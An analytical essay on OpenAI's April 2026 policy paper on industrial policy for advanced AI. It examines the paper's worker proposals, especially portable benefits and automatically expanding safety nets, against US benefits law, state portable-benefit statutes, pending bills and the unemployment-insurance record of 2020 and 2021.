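# Portable benefits, safety nets and access to AI in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper

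## What OpenAI published and what it proposes for workers

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First* is a 13-page policy paper published on 6 April 2026 by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It contains 20 ideas for managing a transition toward superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI. The definition is from the paper's opening lines, which appear in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI calls for sweeping economic reforms amid rapid growth of artificial intelligence* (2026). Nine of the ideas concern workers, access to AI or how to pay for measures in these areas. They include benefits that people keep when they change jobs, public support that expands when AI disrupts employment, a formal say for employees in how their employer uses AI, and a national investment fund in which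 every citizen has a stake.

The paper has no legal force and is not a draft bill. In its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine, challenge or choose among them through the democratic process. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the news site Axios, "Some will be good. Some will be bad," a remark also quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June and has since backed outside research on some of the ideas, which it lists in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

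OpenAI employees wrote the paper, and the company has a large stake in the outcome. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, attributes it to OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments, while the company's newsletter of the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, credits its policy and research teams. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI's stake was no reason to dismiss the paper, but was a reason to make sure that the debate does not end with the company that started it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He argued that changes this large need heavy political work, and without that work he read the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, said that the ideas are not wrong,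 but that most of them are old and there is a gap between naming a solution and building the mechanism for it. Readers can check Feliz's criticism against the paper idea by idea, whereas Leicht's charge concerns motive and will take years to settle.

### The two halves of the paper

OpenAI sorts the 20 ideas into two groups, 11 for "building an open economy" and nine for "building a resilient society". It uses "open economy" to mean one in which people have broad access to AI, can take part in the work and business it makes possible, and share in the resulting prosperity. Economists usually use the term for an economy that trades freely with other countries. The first group contains all the worker proposals, along with one idea on expanding the electricity grid faster and another on AI-equipped laboratories for science. The second group covers safety and accountability, including audits of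 the most capable models, plans for containing dangerous systems, a channel for reporting incidents, and limits on how governments use AI.

OpenAI also uses "industrial policy" more broadly than usual. Economists mostly use the phrase for government support of chosen industries through subsidies, tariffs or public purchasing. OpenAI starts with a similar idea, turning scientific breakthroughs into large industries, but extends the term to public action wherever markets alone are not sufficient and a new technology brings risks and opportunities that existing institutions cannot manage. Under this definition, a change to unemployment benefits counts as industrial policy. OpenAI grants that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, so its argument depends on the claim that the coming period will not be normal.

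To support that claim, OpenAI says that after industrialisation, the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and the New Deal of the 1930s gave Americans labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. Gardels reproduces the passage at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI argues that superintelligence will need something more ambitious. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the New Deal responded to a collapse already under way, with about a quarter of the workforce unemployed in 1933, whereas OpenAI wants legislators to prepare for a disruption whose size and timing nobody knows. This may be why its main proposal for income support would provide extra money only if the damage occurs.

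Three principles run through both halves: share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and democratise access and agency. In the text that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI qualifies the third by allowing that some systems may need controls for safety, and by holding that taking part in the economy should depend on having useful, affordable AI, not the most powerful models.

### The public programmes behind the ideas

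OpenAI writes mostly about the United States but says the solutions must ultimately be global, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes. OpenAI repeatedly mentions five American programmes.

- **Unemployment insurance** is a joint federal and state programme that pays people who lose a job part of their former wage for a limited time.
- **SNAP**, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly food stamps, helps low-income households buy food.
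- **Medicaid** provides health cover to people on low incomes, with the federal government and the states sharing the cost.
- **Medicare** is federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities.
- **Social Security** pays pensions to retired workers and benefits to disabled workers and to the families of workers who have died; the payroll tax, a tax on wages, funds most of it and part of Medicare.

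None of these programmes covers everyone. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, unemployment insurance goes only to people who are actively looking for work and who earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months. The think tank also notes that some eligible workers do not apply or do not receive benefits.

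OpenAI wants existing safety-net programmes to be "fully functional, accessible, and responsive" before any expansion, according to a passage quoted in Nicastro's *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Much of that work would fall to the states, which handle applications for unemployment insurance, SNAP and Medicaid. Some have begun to use AI for it. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers put a system for checking SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on how applicants start an unemployment claim. The article also includes a warning that a mistake by such a system could strip people of essential benefits.

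### The ideas for workers

One worker's case shows how the nine ideas connect. While employed, a claims processor at an insurance company that is bringing in AI would have a formal say in how the company uses it. She would also receive a share of the savings as better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours, which OpenAI calls an efficiency dividend. If her job disappeared, her health cover and retirement saving would continue because they would be tied to her rather than to the job.

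If many others lost their jobs at the same time, measures of displacement would cross a level that legislators had set in advance, and extra support would begin without a new law. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) describes this mechanism. The support would include wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would wind down as the labour market recovered. Meanwhile, the claims processor might train for care work, or set up a business and use AI to do the accounts. As a citizen, she would hold a stake in the national fund, and taxes that lean more on capital and less on wages would help pay for the public programmes.

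Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes the tax passage in full. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* includes the wording on working hours and measurement. OpenAI phrases most of the ideas in its list as instructions without naming who should carry them out ("Give workers formal input"), so the second column of the table below sometimes shows the body that would have to decide on the idea.

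| Idea | Who would act | What OpenAI specifies | What OpenAI leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | Employers, with their employees | Formal input into AI use; dangerous, repetitive or physically demanding tasks as places to start | Whether input means consultation or a veto | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| Efficiency dividends | Employers and unions, with incentives | Pilots of a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay, then a permanent shorter week or bankable time off | How to measure the gain; what share workers get | Research Live; The Decoder |
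| Portable benefits | Legislators, employers, benefit providers | Platforms that pool contributions from several sources into standard personal accounts | Who contributes, how much, and who runs the platform | Nicastro |
| Adaptive safety nets | Legislators and benefit agencies | Real-time measurement; cash, training and wage insurance that start and stop automatically | Which measure counts, at what level; the size of payments | OpenAI; Research Live |
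| Human-centred work | Governments | More jobs in care, education and community services; a "family benefit" for caregivers | Pay in those jobs; the size of the benefit | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Governments and worker organisations | Micro-grants, model contracts and shared back-office services | Who funds the grants, and how large they are | Nicastro; The Decoder |
| Right to AI | Governments and AI companies | Affordable, widespread access with training, including free or low-cost options | What the minimum service includes; who pays | OpenAI; The Decoder |
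| Public Wealth Fund | Legislators and AI companies | Diversified long-term investments; returns that could go directly to citizens | The source of the money; the size of payouts | Gardels |
| Modern tax base | Legislators | More revenue from capital gains at the top, corporate income and AI-driven returns; possible taxes on automated labour | Rates; what counts as automated labour | Angelo |

OpenAI's proposals vary in detail. An employer could start the working-week pilot fairly soon, because OpenAI specifies the hours, the rule on pay, who would run it and the test, which is whether productivity holds up. The Public Wealth Fund is much less developed, since OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out its financing. The safety-net proposal falls in between. Research Live quotes OpenAI on the kinds of figures that would trigger benefits, including unemployment rates and indicators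 of displacement in particular regions or industries. That description would fit a trigger set at a one-point rise in unemployment, which would release benefits in an ordinary recession, or at a five-point rise, which would have required a slump like those of 2009 and 2020.

OpenAI also words its proposals as options. Policymakers "could" rebalance the tax base, and returns from the fund "could" go to citizens. A legislator can therefore borrow the name of an idea, adopt a small part of its content and contradict nothing in the paper. Feliz's complaint holds for anyone judging a bill said to be based on the paper, since the paper offers few standards for finding the bill inadequate.

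It is also unclear whether the proposals would work if adopted separately. OpenAI invites readers to choose among them. Nicastro, writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, welcomes portable benefits and the help for new businesses but rejects the taxes, the fund and the larger safety net, arguing that they would discourage investment and give more money to a government that manages it badly. His selection is coherent and would spare the Treasury most of the cost, but nobody would have to pay into the claims processor's account while she is out of work.

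### From the 2025 blueprints to April 2026

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025, *AI in America*, came out fifteen months earlier and has no proposal on benefits or income support. It is about winning a race with China through chips, data, energy and talent. It calls for faster permits, federal backing for infrastructure, and national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. It discusses workers chiefly as people who will fill "tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs" in the construction boom, and as people who need an AI education. OpenAI wanted a national strategy for that education, and wanted AI companies to supply public universities with computing power to train a local workforce.

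Over the following summer and autumn, OpenAI turned to workers directly. It argued for a "Right to AI" in an August essay in Semafor, *To get AI right, it should be a right*, and in September it launched a certification scheme and a jobs platform with *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025). Its Workforce Blueprint, *AI at Work* (2025), followed in October. In the foreword, Ronnie Chatterji, then the company's chief economist, judged that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer". He also cited evidence on the other side. In OpenAI's own tests, its best models matched or beat professionals on about half of a set of economically valuable tasks, and a working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford had found some evidence of falling employment among people early in their careers.

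Nearly all the October remedies involved training, job matching or AI adoption. OpenAI promised to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 through its certificates. It asked for grants to let small businesses release staff for courses, and suggested that two federal research programmes for small firms, which distribute more than $4 billion a year, should also pay for AI adoption. Local "talent hubs" would bring together employers, colleges and unions to design courses, and could offer childcare and travel money to help more people attend. These proposals assume that people who complete the training will find suitable jobs.

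In April 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on that assumption. Wage insurance is useful only if some displaced workers will have to accept lower pay, and shifting taxes from wages to capital is urgent only if wages will supply less of the revenue. Neither idea was among the main proposals of 2025, and nor were the automatic safety net, portable benefits, the shorter week, the family benefit or the Public Wealth Fund. Access to AI, training and help for small firms carried over, but the October "starter kits" were for existing businesses, while the April package is for workers who want to start one. In October OpenAI itself supplied several of the remedies and set a target and a date for one of them. In April it leaves most of the work to legislators and employers, and makes no comparable commitment on any idea in the table.

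Most of the ideas that were new for OpenAI had already been discussed in Washington. Feliz, who worked in the Senate in 2023 and 2024, told Goldman that the paper's broad themes had all come up at nine forums on AI policy there, and that she still had her handwritten notes. Gardels points out that Altman had already proposed that companies above a certain value pay 2.5% of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares. That plan is more definite than the one OpenAI published. Anyone who has to turn these ideas into law mostly benefits from their age. Vincent, a researcher who posted his reaction on the day of publication, expected a good deal of past policy work to draw on, and even some empirical evidence.

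## Building benefits that move with the worker

OpenAI's portable benefits would include health care, retirement saving and training. They depend on platforms that "pool contributions from multiple sources" into "standardized accounts", as quoted by Nicastro. On the plainest reading, the platforms would collect the contributions that various payers make for one worker and put them in her own account. That is closer to a savings plan than to an insurance pool, which takes in money from many people and pays it out to the few who fall ill.

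Many American laws and bills are labeled "portable benefits", but nearly all of them concern independent contractors, such as app delivery workers, freelance programmers and self-employed truckers. OpenAI's idea is broader and includes employees like the claims processor, who has one employer. The portable benefits laws that states have passed since 2023 would not help her unless she lost that job and began to freelance.

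### Why American benefits come with the job

During the Second World War the federal government capped wages but let employers offer health insurance on top, and many did so to attract scarce workers. Congress confirmed in 1954 that workers would owe no tax on the premiums their employers paid, so a dollar of insurance became worth more to most of them than a dollar of pay. Covering workplaces also suits insurers, because people who shop for insurance on their own are more likely than average to be ill, whereas a company's staff were hired to do a job and include plenty of healthy people. A portable system needs a substitute for both the tax break and the mix of risks.

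Job lock is the tendency to stay in a job only to keep its benefits. Nicastro praises OpenAI for recognising the problem but doesn't estimate its size. The best-known estimate is from the economist Brigitte Madrian, who used a 1987 survey to compare workers who would lose a lot by giving up their employer's insurance with workers who would lose little. She concluded in 1994 that job lock cut voluntary departures among insured workers by a quarter, from 16% to 12% a year. Kanika Kapur reanalysed the same survey in 1998 and found no significant effect.

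Both estimates predate a change in the law. Madrian was measuring the fear that a new insurer would refuse to cover an existing illness, which the Affordable Care Act (ACA) has barred insurers from doing since 2014. The job lock that remains is mostly due to the price of insurance. Job lock affects people who want to leave their jobs but feel they cannot, so even a large estimate would not show that portable accounts help people who have lost their jobs.

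### Who is covered

Estimates of how many people work independently vary widely. Palagashvili, in *Portable Benefits and the Future of Retirement Access for Independent Workers*, puts the number of Americans with some income from freelancing, contracting or self-employment at more than 30 million, but only about 11.9 million rely on it as their main job. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, puts the share as high as one worker in three in the committee's 2025 white paper, *Portable Benefits*, and says at least seven federal agencies describe these workers in different terms. A scheme for everyone with freelance income would include many people who already have insurance through a main job or a spouse, while one limited to full-time freelancers would miss employees who are about to start freelancing full-time.

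The broadest proposal comes from ten former Biden appointees to the Labor Department. In *Principles for Worker-Centered Benefits Programs*, Boesch, Evermore and colleagues (2025) call for automatic coverage for everyone who works, including family caregivers where appropriate. The Aspen Institute's *Designing Portable Benefits* adds the useful condition that benefits should be prorated, so that each payer contributes in proportion to the work it buys.

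California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, lacks that condition. It requires ride and delivery companies to offer drivers accident insurance and a health stipend, but drivers qualify for the stipend only if they average at least 15 hours a week of active work on one company's app. A driver who averages ten hours a week on each of three apps gets no stipend, despite working 30 hours in total.

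### Who pays, and what 6% buys

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a month from one client, $1,500 from another and $500 from a third, and each pays an extra 6% into her benefits account. The account receives $120, $90 and $30, or $240 a month. According to Cassidy, the average unsubsidised premium on the federal insurance marketplace in 2025 was nearly $500 a month for a 40-year-old and up to $1,600 for a family of four.

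| Her situation | Paid in each month | Share of a $500 premium |
|---|---|---|
| All three clients contribute 6% | $240 | 48% |
| Only the largest client agrees to contribute | $120 | 24% |
| The largest client stops hiring her | $120 | 24% |
| All three contribute 12.5% | $500 | 100% |
| All her work stops | $0 | 0% |

Even the cheapest plans averaged $379 for a 40-year-old, which would have used up the whole $240 and left nothing for retirement or training. Insurers then widened the gap by raising marketplace premiums by about a quarter on average for 2026. On $48,000 a year she might qualify for a federal subsidy, but then the subsidy, more than the account, would make the insurance affordable. Her clients would have to add 40% to her pay to cover the family premium.

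The second row matters most for judging a bill, because contributions under the new state laws are voluntary. Boesch and colleagues want the businesses that hire workers to help pay, and they also allow for money from workers, customers and the public. But economists generally find that employers recover much of the cost of a required benefit by paying lower wages, so a 12.5% rule would probably reduce the cash the three clients offered her.

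### Saving for yourself or insuring one another

If the worker in the example withdrew nothing for a year, she would have $2,880. That would cover a $500 monthly premium for just under six months, and without insurance a single hospital stay could cost several times as much. Individual saving works well for retirement, when nearly everyone hopes to draw the money, and reasonably well for a training course. It works badly for illness, disability or the birth of a child, which affect people unevenly and often come before they have saved much.

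Supporters of portable benefits still tend to build their proposals around individual accounts. Palagashvili defines portable benefits as accounts that workers own, and The Fulcrum's *Gig Workers Need a Portable Safety Net* (2026) proposes Individual Security Accounts. Boesch and colleagues include pooled financing among their principles and give paid family and medical leave as an example. By early 2025, 13 states and the District of Columbia had created such leave programmes, all but one funded by pooled payroll taxes. Rosanes (2026), in *Sixteen PFML programs, no unified standards, and more states coming*, puts the total at 16 after Virginia became the first Southern state to pass a mandatory scheme.

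Workers in these programmes can change employers without losing the protection because the state holds the fund. Self-employed workers are less secure, since most of the programmes let them opt in instead of covering them automatically. Opt-in coverage attracts people who already expect to make a claim, which makes the pool more expensive. The Center for American Progress' *Self-Employed Workers’ Access to State Paid Leave Programs in 2026* (2026) credits states with opening paid leave to the self-employed but calls for better access.

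### Who runs the account, and how governments tax it

If three clients each chose a different provider, the worker would own three small portable accounts and pay three sets of fees. OpenAI's word "standardized" suggests a remedy, but somebody has to set the standard and run the platform. The Aspen Institute's *Portable nonemployer retirement benefits* (2019) examined six kinds of retirement plan that need no employer, including plans run by professional associations, such as the American Bar Association's, which was already 55 years old. The paper's tests for choosing among them include whether members trust the sponsor, how long they stay, and whether the sponsor's interests match theirs. A delivery company that picks the provider for its own couriers may do poorly on the last test. Boesch and colleagues prefer public administration wherever possible and want strong public oversight where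 a private body administers the benefits.

Taxes can reduce a contribution before the worker spends any of it. An employer's payment toward an employee's health plan is exempt from income and payroll tax, but a client's payment into a freelancer's account normally counts as earnings. The freelancer would owe about $34 of the $240 in self-employment tax alone. She can deduct health premiums when calculating her income tax, but not her self-employment tax.

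Some states have tried to close the gap. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Idaho Enacts Portable Benefit Plan Act, Offering Tax Breaks for Contractors* (2026), clients in Idaho can deduct their whole contribution and contractors can leave it out of their taxable income. The payroll company Deel describes similar terms in Alabama. But a state can waive only its own taxes, and most workers pay more in federal tax.

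### When benefits count as evidence of employment

Employees have rights to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and union representation that contractors generally lack. Companies can therefore save money by calling workers contractors, and courts decide whether the label is correct. Cassidy's white paper describes the main tests. For union rights and for ERISA, the federal benefits law, judges use the common-law test and ask mainly whether the company has the right to control the work. For the minimum wage, they use the economic realities test and ask whether the worker depends on the business. Several states use a stricter "ABC" test, which treats every worker as an employee unless the company proves three things about the job.

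Cassidy considers it "certain" that giving benefits to independent workers triggers employee status. Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles labour law, took the opposite view in July 2025. He told colleagues that no law stops companies from offering such benefits and that there is "no reason to believe" they would create an employment relationship (Scott, 2025, *Ranking Member Scott's Opening Statement on Committee Republicans' Proposals*).

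Both men overstate their case. The Supreme Court named employee benefits as a factor in the common-law test in 1989 and 1992, which is hard to reconcile with Scott's claim. But it also listed about a dozen other factors and made no single factor decisive. A $30 contribution will not turn a freelance illustrator into an employee, but it could decide a close case, and a delivery company may have tens of thousands of those. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* reports that offering benefits tends to weaken a company's argument that its workers are contractors.

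The usual legislative answer is a safe harbour, a rule that courts may not count benefits as evidence of employment. Cassidy's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act* (2025), or S. 2210, would create one for all federal laws. It protects benefits that a worker can keep after she stops working for the company, but a separate clause goes beyond the bill's stated purpose and protects any benefit "of a type that is commonly provided to a full-time employee". A company could therefore offer health insurance that ended when the work ended and still be protected. The bill also does not require anyone to contribute to benefits.

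A new federal rule does not change most of this. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced on 19 November that from 22 January 2027 it will decide whether someone is an employee under the minimum wage law mainly by the worker's control over the work and opportunity for profit or loss. It is the department's third rule on the subject since 2021, and each of the last two replaced the one before. The rule does not change state law or the tax code, so a company could comply with it and still face a claim under either.

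### What federal benefits law prevents

ERISA, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, governs most private employers' health and retirement plans. It obstructs portable benefits by reserving many plans for people with an employer and by limiting what states can require.

Association health plans show how hard it is to get around the first limit. These plans let several employers buy insurance together as one large employer, which usually costs less. In 2018 the first Trump administration issued a rule that let self-employed people with no staff join. A federal court struck down much of the rule in 2019, before independent workers could use it, and the Labor Department rescinded it in 2024. Cassidy wants Congress to write the permission into ERISA. He considers it an advantage that these plans avoid much of the regulation that applies to insurance for individuals and small firms,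 and so can cover less. That would suit healthy young workers, but if enough of them left the ACA marketplaces, average costs there would rise for those who stayed, including displaced workers with a chronic illness.

Cassidy would also let contractors use the accounts through which employers reimburse staff for insurance they buy themselves. For retirement, he favours pooled plans shared by many small firms, and SEP accounts, which are individual pensions that several clients could pay into. Companies could enrol contractors automatically at 2% of base pay. Only about one in five independent workers takes part in a 401(k)-type workplace savings plan, and automatic enrolment has worked well for employees. But he would also lift audit requirements and, for accounts that workers direct themselves, the legal duty of those running the plan to act in savers' interests. These protections may matter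 more to freelancers than to employees, because freelancers have no personnel department to complain to.

The second limit affects any state that wants to make employers pay. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down a Maryland law that required very large employers to spend 8% of payroll on health care or pay the difference to the state. The following year another appeals court upheld a San Francisco ordinance that gave employers a similar choice between spending on health care and paying the city. A tax that pays for a public fund, as in paid leave, would be legally safer for a state than an order to add something to company plans. Contractors fall largely outside ERISA, which is one reason states have been able to act so quickly on benefit accounts for them.

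### Union funds, black cars and delivery pilots

Construction workers have had portable benefits for generations. A carpenter may work for five contractors in a year, and each pays a set amount per hour into a fund jointly run by union and employer trustees. About 11 million Americans belong to multi-employer pension plans of this kind. Many of the health funds also keep an "hour bank", which lets members save surplus hours from busy months to stay insured between jobs. Of the models in use, this one comes closest to what a displaced worker needs, but it depends on a union agreement that sets the contribution and enough employers still paying in. The Central States fund, which mainly covers truck drivers, lost so many contributing companies over the decades that the federal government promised it about $36 billion in 2022 to prevent pension cuts. If AI eliminated an industry's jobs, a fund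 confined to that industry would lose its contributions much faster.

In 1999, New York State created the Black Car Fund, which covers contractors without a union contract. The fund provides workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries on the job, to drivers of cars that passengers book in advance. Passengers pay for it through a surcharge, which in recent years has been between 2.5% and 3% of the fare. By law, the fund is the drivers' employer for this purpose only, which avoids the argument over whether they are employees or contractors. Drivers are covered automatically and stay covered when they switch companies. The surcharge pays for injury insurance and some smaller extras, but it is too small to pay for a family's health plan or a pension.

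The delivery company DoorDash began a pilot in Pennsylvania in 2024 and deposits 4% of eligible couriers' earnings before tips. At that rate, the worker in the example would get $160 a month from her three clients, about a third of a single person's premium. Georgia and Maryland have pilots too. Palagashvili, who supports the approach, cites all three as signs of momentum but gives no figures on how many couriers joined, what they saved or whether more of them gained insurance. Legislators should ask for these results before copying the model.

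States have already begun passing portable benefits laws. Utah passed the first safe harbour in 2023, and Gibson (2026) counted nine states with such laws by late July 2026. The total is at least ten, because his list omits New Hampshire, where the governor signed a bill on 2 July, according to WorkCompCentral's *Governor Approves Portable Benefits Plans for Contractors* (2026). The idea has met little resistance in some states, such as Wyoming, where the final Senate vote was 31 to 0 (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). Industry has also supported bills across the country that are similar to Georgia's law, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia Enables Gig Worker Benefit Funds Without Status Change* (2026).

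| State | Date | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2023 | Public bodies and companies may offer health, disability or unemployment benefits | Senate HELP Committee |
| Tennessee | 2025 | Similar to Utah's law | Senate HELP Committee |
| Alabama | In force 31 December 2025 | Full deduction for companies; no state tax for workers | Deel |
| Wyoming | Signed 6 March 2026 | Voluntary contributions | Wyoming Legislature; Palagashvili |
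| Idaho | Enacted 23 March 2026 | Full deduction for clients; no state tax for workers | Bloomberg Tax |
| Georgia | Signed 11 May 2026 | Companies such as Uber and DoorDash may contribute | Bloomberg Tax |
| West Virginia | In force 12 June 2026 | Safe harbour with state tax relief | Deel |
| New Hampshire | Signed 2 July 2026 | Health, disability and related costs | WorkCompCentral |
| Kansas and Louisiana | By late July 2026 | On Gibson's list of enacted laws | Gibson |

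Cassidy concedes that the Utah and Tennessee safe harbours do not extend to federal law, and the same limit applies to every state in the table. A company that contributes in Idaho gains protection from a claim under state law, but a federal court can still consider the contribution.

### Where the bills in Congress stand

Cassidy turned his white paper into legislation within months. He and other committee members introduced four bills ahead of a hearing on 17 July 2025, according to Groom Law Group's *This Week from the Hill* (2025). Besides the safe harbour, they included S. 2217, which would open pooled retirement plans and SEP accounts to independent workers and pay for federal pilots, according to the Georgetown Center for Retirement Initiatives. S. 2210 was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page for the bill, *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers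 Act*.

The House version, the Modern Worker Security Act (H.R. 1320), advanced further. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, introduced it in February 2025. The committee approved it 19 to 16 that July, and on 20 February 2026 it joined the list of bills awaiting a floor vote, according to the Government Publishing Office record. All nine cosponsors in the record are Republicans.

Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next Congress will be less friendly to them. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November, as Senator John Cornyn wrote in a post that Cassidy shared and that appears in Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*. Cassidy is also leaving the Senate. A federal safe harbour will need new sponsors and probably a concession to Democrats, such as a required contribution.

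### Mobility against employee rights

Nicastro argues that portable benefits let workers move to better jobs because they don't depend on an employer for insurance. Palagashvili, another supporter, cites surveys in which about 80% of independent workers prefer to remain independent and 81% of the self-employed want portable benefits. Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026) adds that benefits help businesses recruit and keep people. Supporters also warn against the main alternative, reclassifying contractors as employees. Cassidy cites a study by Palagashvili and others in which self-employment fell by 6.4% and overall employment by 4.8% in nine states that adopted the ABC test. The drop in overall employment is surprisingly large for a rule about contractors, and I would want other researchers to reproduce it before basing a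 law on it.

Labour advocates fear that the accounts will become a cheap replacement for employee rights. Scott quoted the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, which called the accounts "fake 'portable benefits'" and urged Congress to strengthen the insurance programmes that already follow workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, estimates that a typical construction worker loses up to $19,526 a year in pay and benefits by working as a contractor. The $2,880 from the three-client example would cover about 15% of that loss.

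Much of the disagreement depends on what the worker would have had otherwise. A freelance designer with a dozen clients would not have been anyone's employee, so a contribution from any of them is a gain. A warehouse worker wrongly classified as a contractor loses if the account helps the company keep that classification. Under a safe harbour like Cassidy's, courts would disregard the benefits in both cases when deciding whether someone is an employee. AI could make the second case more common. An insurer that automates half of its claims work might dismiss the processors and hire some of them back by the task, with 6% accounts in place of a health plan. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting the safe harbour to people who plainly run their own business, or by requiring a contribution large enough to remove most of the saving from reclassifying staff as contractors.

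### When there is no employer at all

American workers have had a form of portable health insurance since 1986. Under a law known as COBRA, most people who lose a job at a company with 20 or more staff can stay on its health plan, usually for up to 18 months. The employer's contribution does not move with them, so they must pay the full premium plus a fee of up to 2%. Many decline because they cannot afford it.

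An account on OpenAI's model would have the same weakness unless someone kept paying into it. The claims processor would keep her retirement savings, and she could spend a training balance when she most needed it. Her health insurance would last only as long as the money she had set aside, and if the monthly contributions had all gone on premiums, she would have no money left to continue it. In most states she could turn to Medicaid once her income was low enough, but that public programme would be available without the account.

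Boesch and colleagues propose that workers keep their earned benefits while unemployed, with pooled funds paying for them. An hour bank can maintain benefits this way for a few months. For longer periods of unemployment, the public would have to fund the contributions, alongside unemployment benefits or wage insurance. OpenAI's phrase "multiple sources" would allow this. For a million displaced workers over six months, paying $240 a month into each worker's account would cost $1.44 billion, and paying a $500 monthly premium for each would cost $3 billion. Neither S. 2210 nor the typical state framework that Palagashvili describes includes such a payment.

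## Deciding when the safety net should expand

Governments would need a rule for when to start paying into a displaced worker's account. OpenAI proposes that they first get existing programmes working at scale, then track AI's effect on wages and jobs. Once the figures "exceed pre-defined thresholds" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*, 2026), governments would offer more help, such as unemployment benefits or job training.

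OpenAI doesn't say which official statistic should trigger the expansion, or at what level. It also doesn't say whether Congress, the Labor Department or the states would set the threshold, or who would certify that the economy had crossed it. Legislators have a precedent in the automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits, which the United States has had since 1970, though its record is poor.

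### How the system coped in 2020 and 2021

More than 20 million Americans lost their jobs within a few weeks in spring 2020. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* describes how outdated state computers delayed payments and limited what lawmakers could offer. Many in Congress wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but most states could not reprogram their computers quickly enough, so everyone on benefits got the same extra $600 a week. Economists at the University of Chicago estimated that about two-thirds of eligible workers could collect more in benefits than they had earned in wages.

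Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for contractors, gig workers and others not covered by the ordinary programme. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 38 days to make their first PUA payment. Once running, the emergency programmes reached far more people than the ordinary one. In 2019, about 28% of unemployed Americans received benefits. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the share at up to 88% during the expansion. The share was 90% in California but 25% in Florida. More than a fifth of Florida's claimants used up their benefits during 2020, compared with 6% nationally, and the think tank links the state's low coverage to its short benefit period.

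The speed and breadth led to large losses. *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), puts the loss to fraud and improper payments at more than $200 billion across PUA and the other temporary programmes. Congress's auditors estimated the fraud alone at $100 billion to $135 billion. PUA was especially vulnerable to fraud because applicants at first certified their own eligibility, and freelancers have no employer to confirm their work. AEI cites New Jersey's labour commissioner, who called the programme a "perfect recipe for fraud" and advised Congress never to pass another like it.

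AEI takes this as a reason not to revive PUA. It is also a reason to build the checks before a crisis, since Congress wrote the programme in days and states had to run it with whatever records they had. Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, said in a joint statement that state systems were often unable to keep up and "too vulnerable to fraud" (Senate Finance Committee (2024)). Congress provided $2 billion to modernise the systems in 2021 but took back half of it in 2023. Federal grants for running unemployment insurance also rise and fall with the number of claims, so states tend to have the fewest trained staff just before a surge.

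### What a displaced worker can count on now

The claims processor's unemployment benefits would depend heavily on where they live. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, most states pay for up to 26 weeks and Massachusetts for up to 30, while Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of the average weekly wage. The think tank also reports that claims in 2026 have not risen in line with unemployment, and it cites a 2022 government survey in which almost 75% of potentially eligible people had not applied. A trigger that adds weeks to existing claims would not help people who never apply.

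In addition to its triggers, Wyden's new bill addresses some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which he introduced on 23 October, would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028, set minimum weekly payments, and abolish the unpaid waiting week. The 26-week minimum would more than double Florida's limit, whether or not anyone could show that AI had harmed the labour market.

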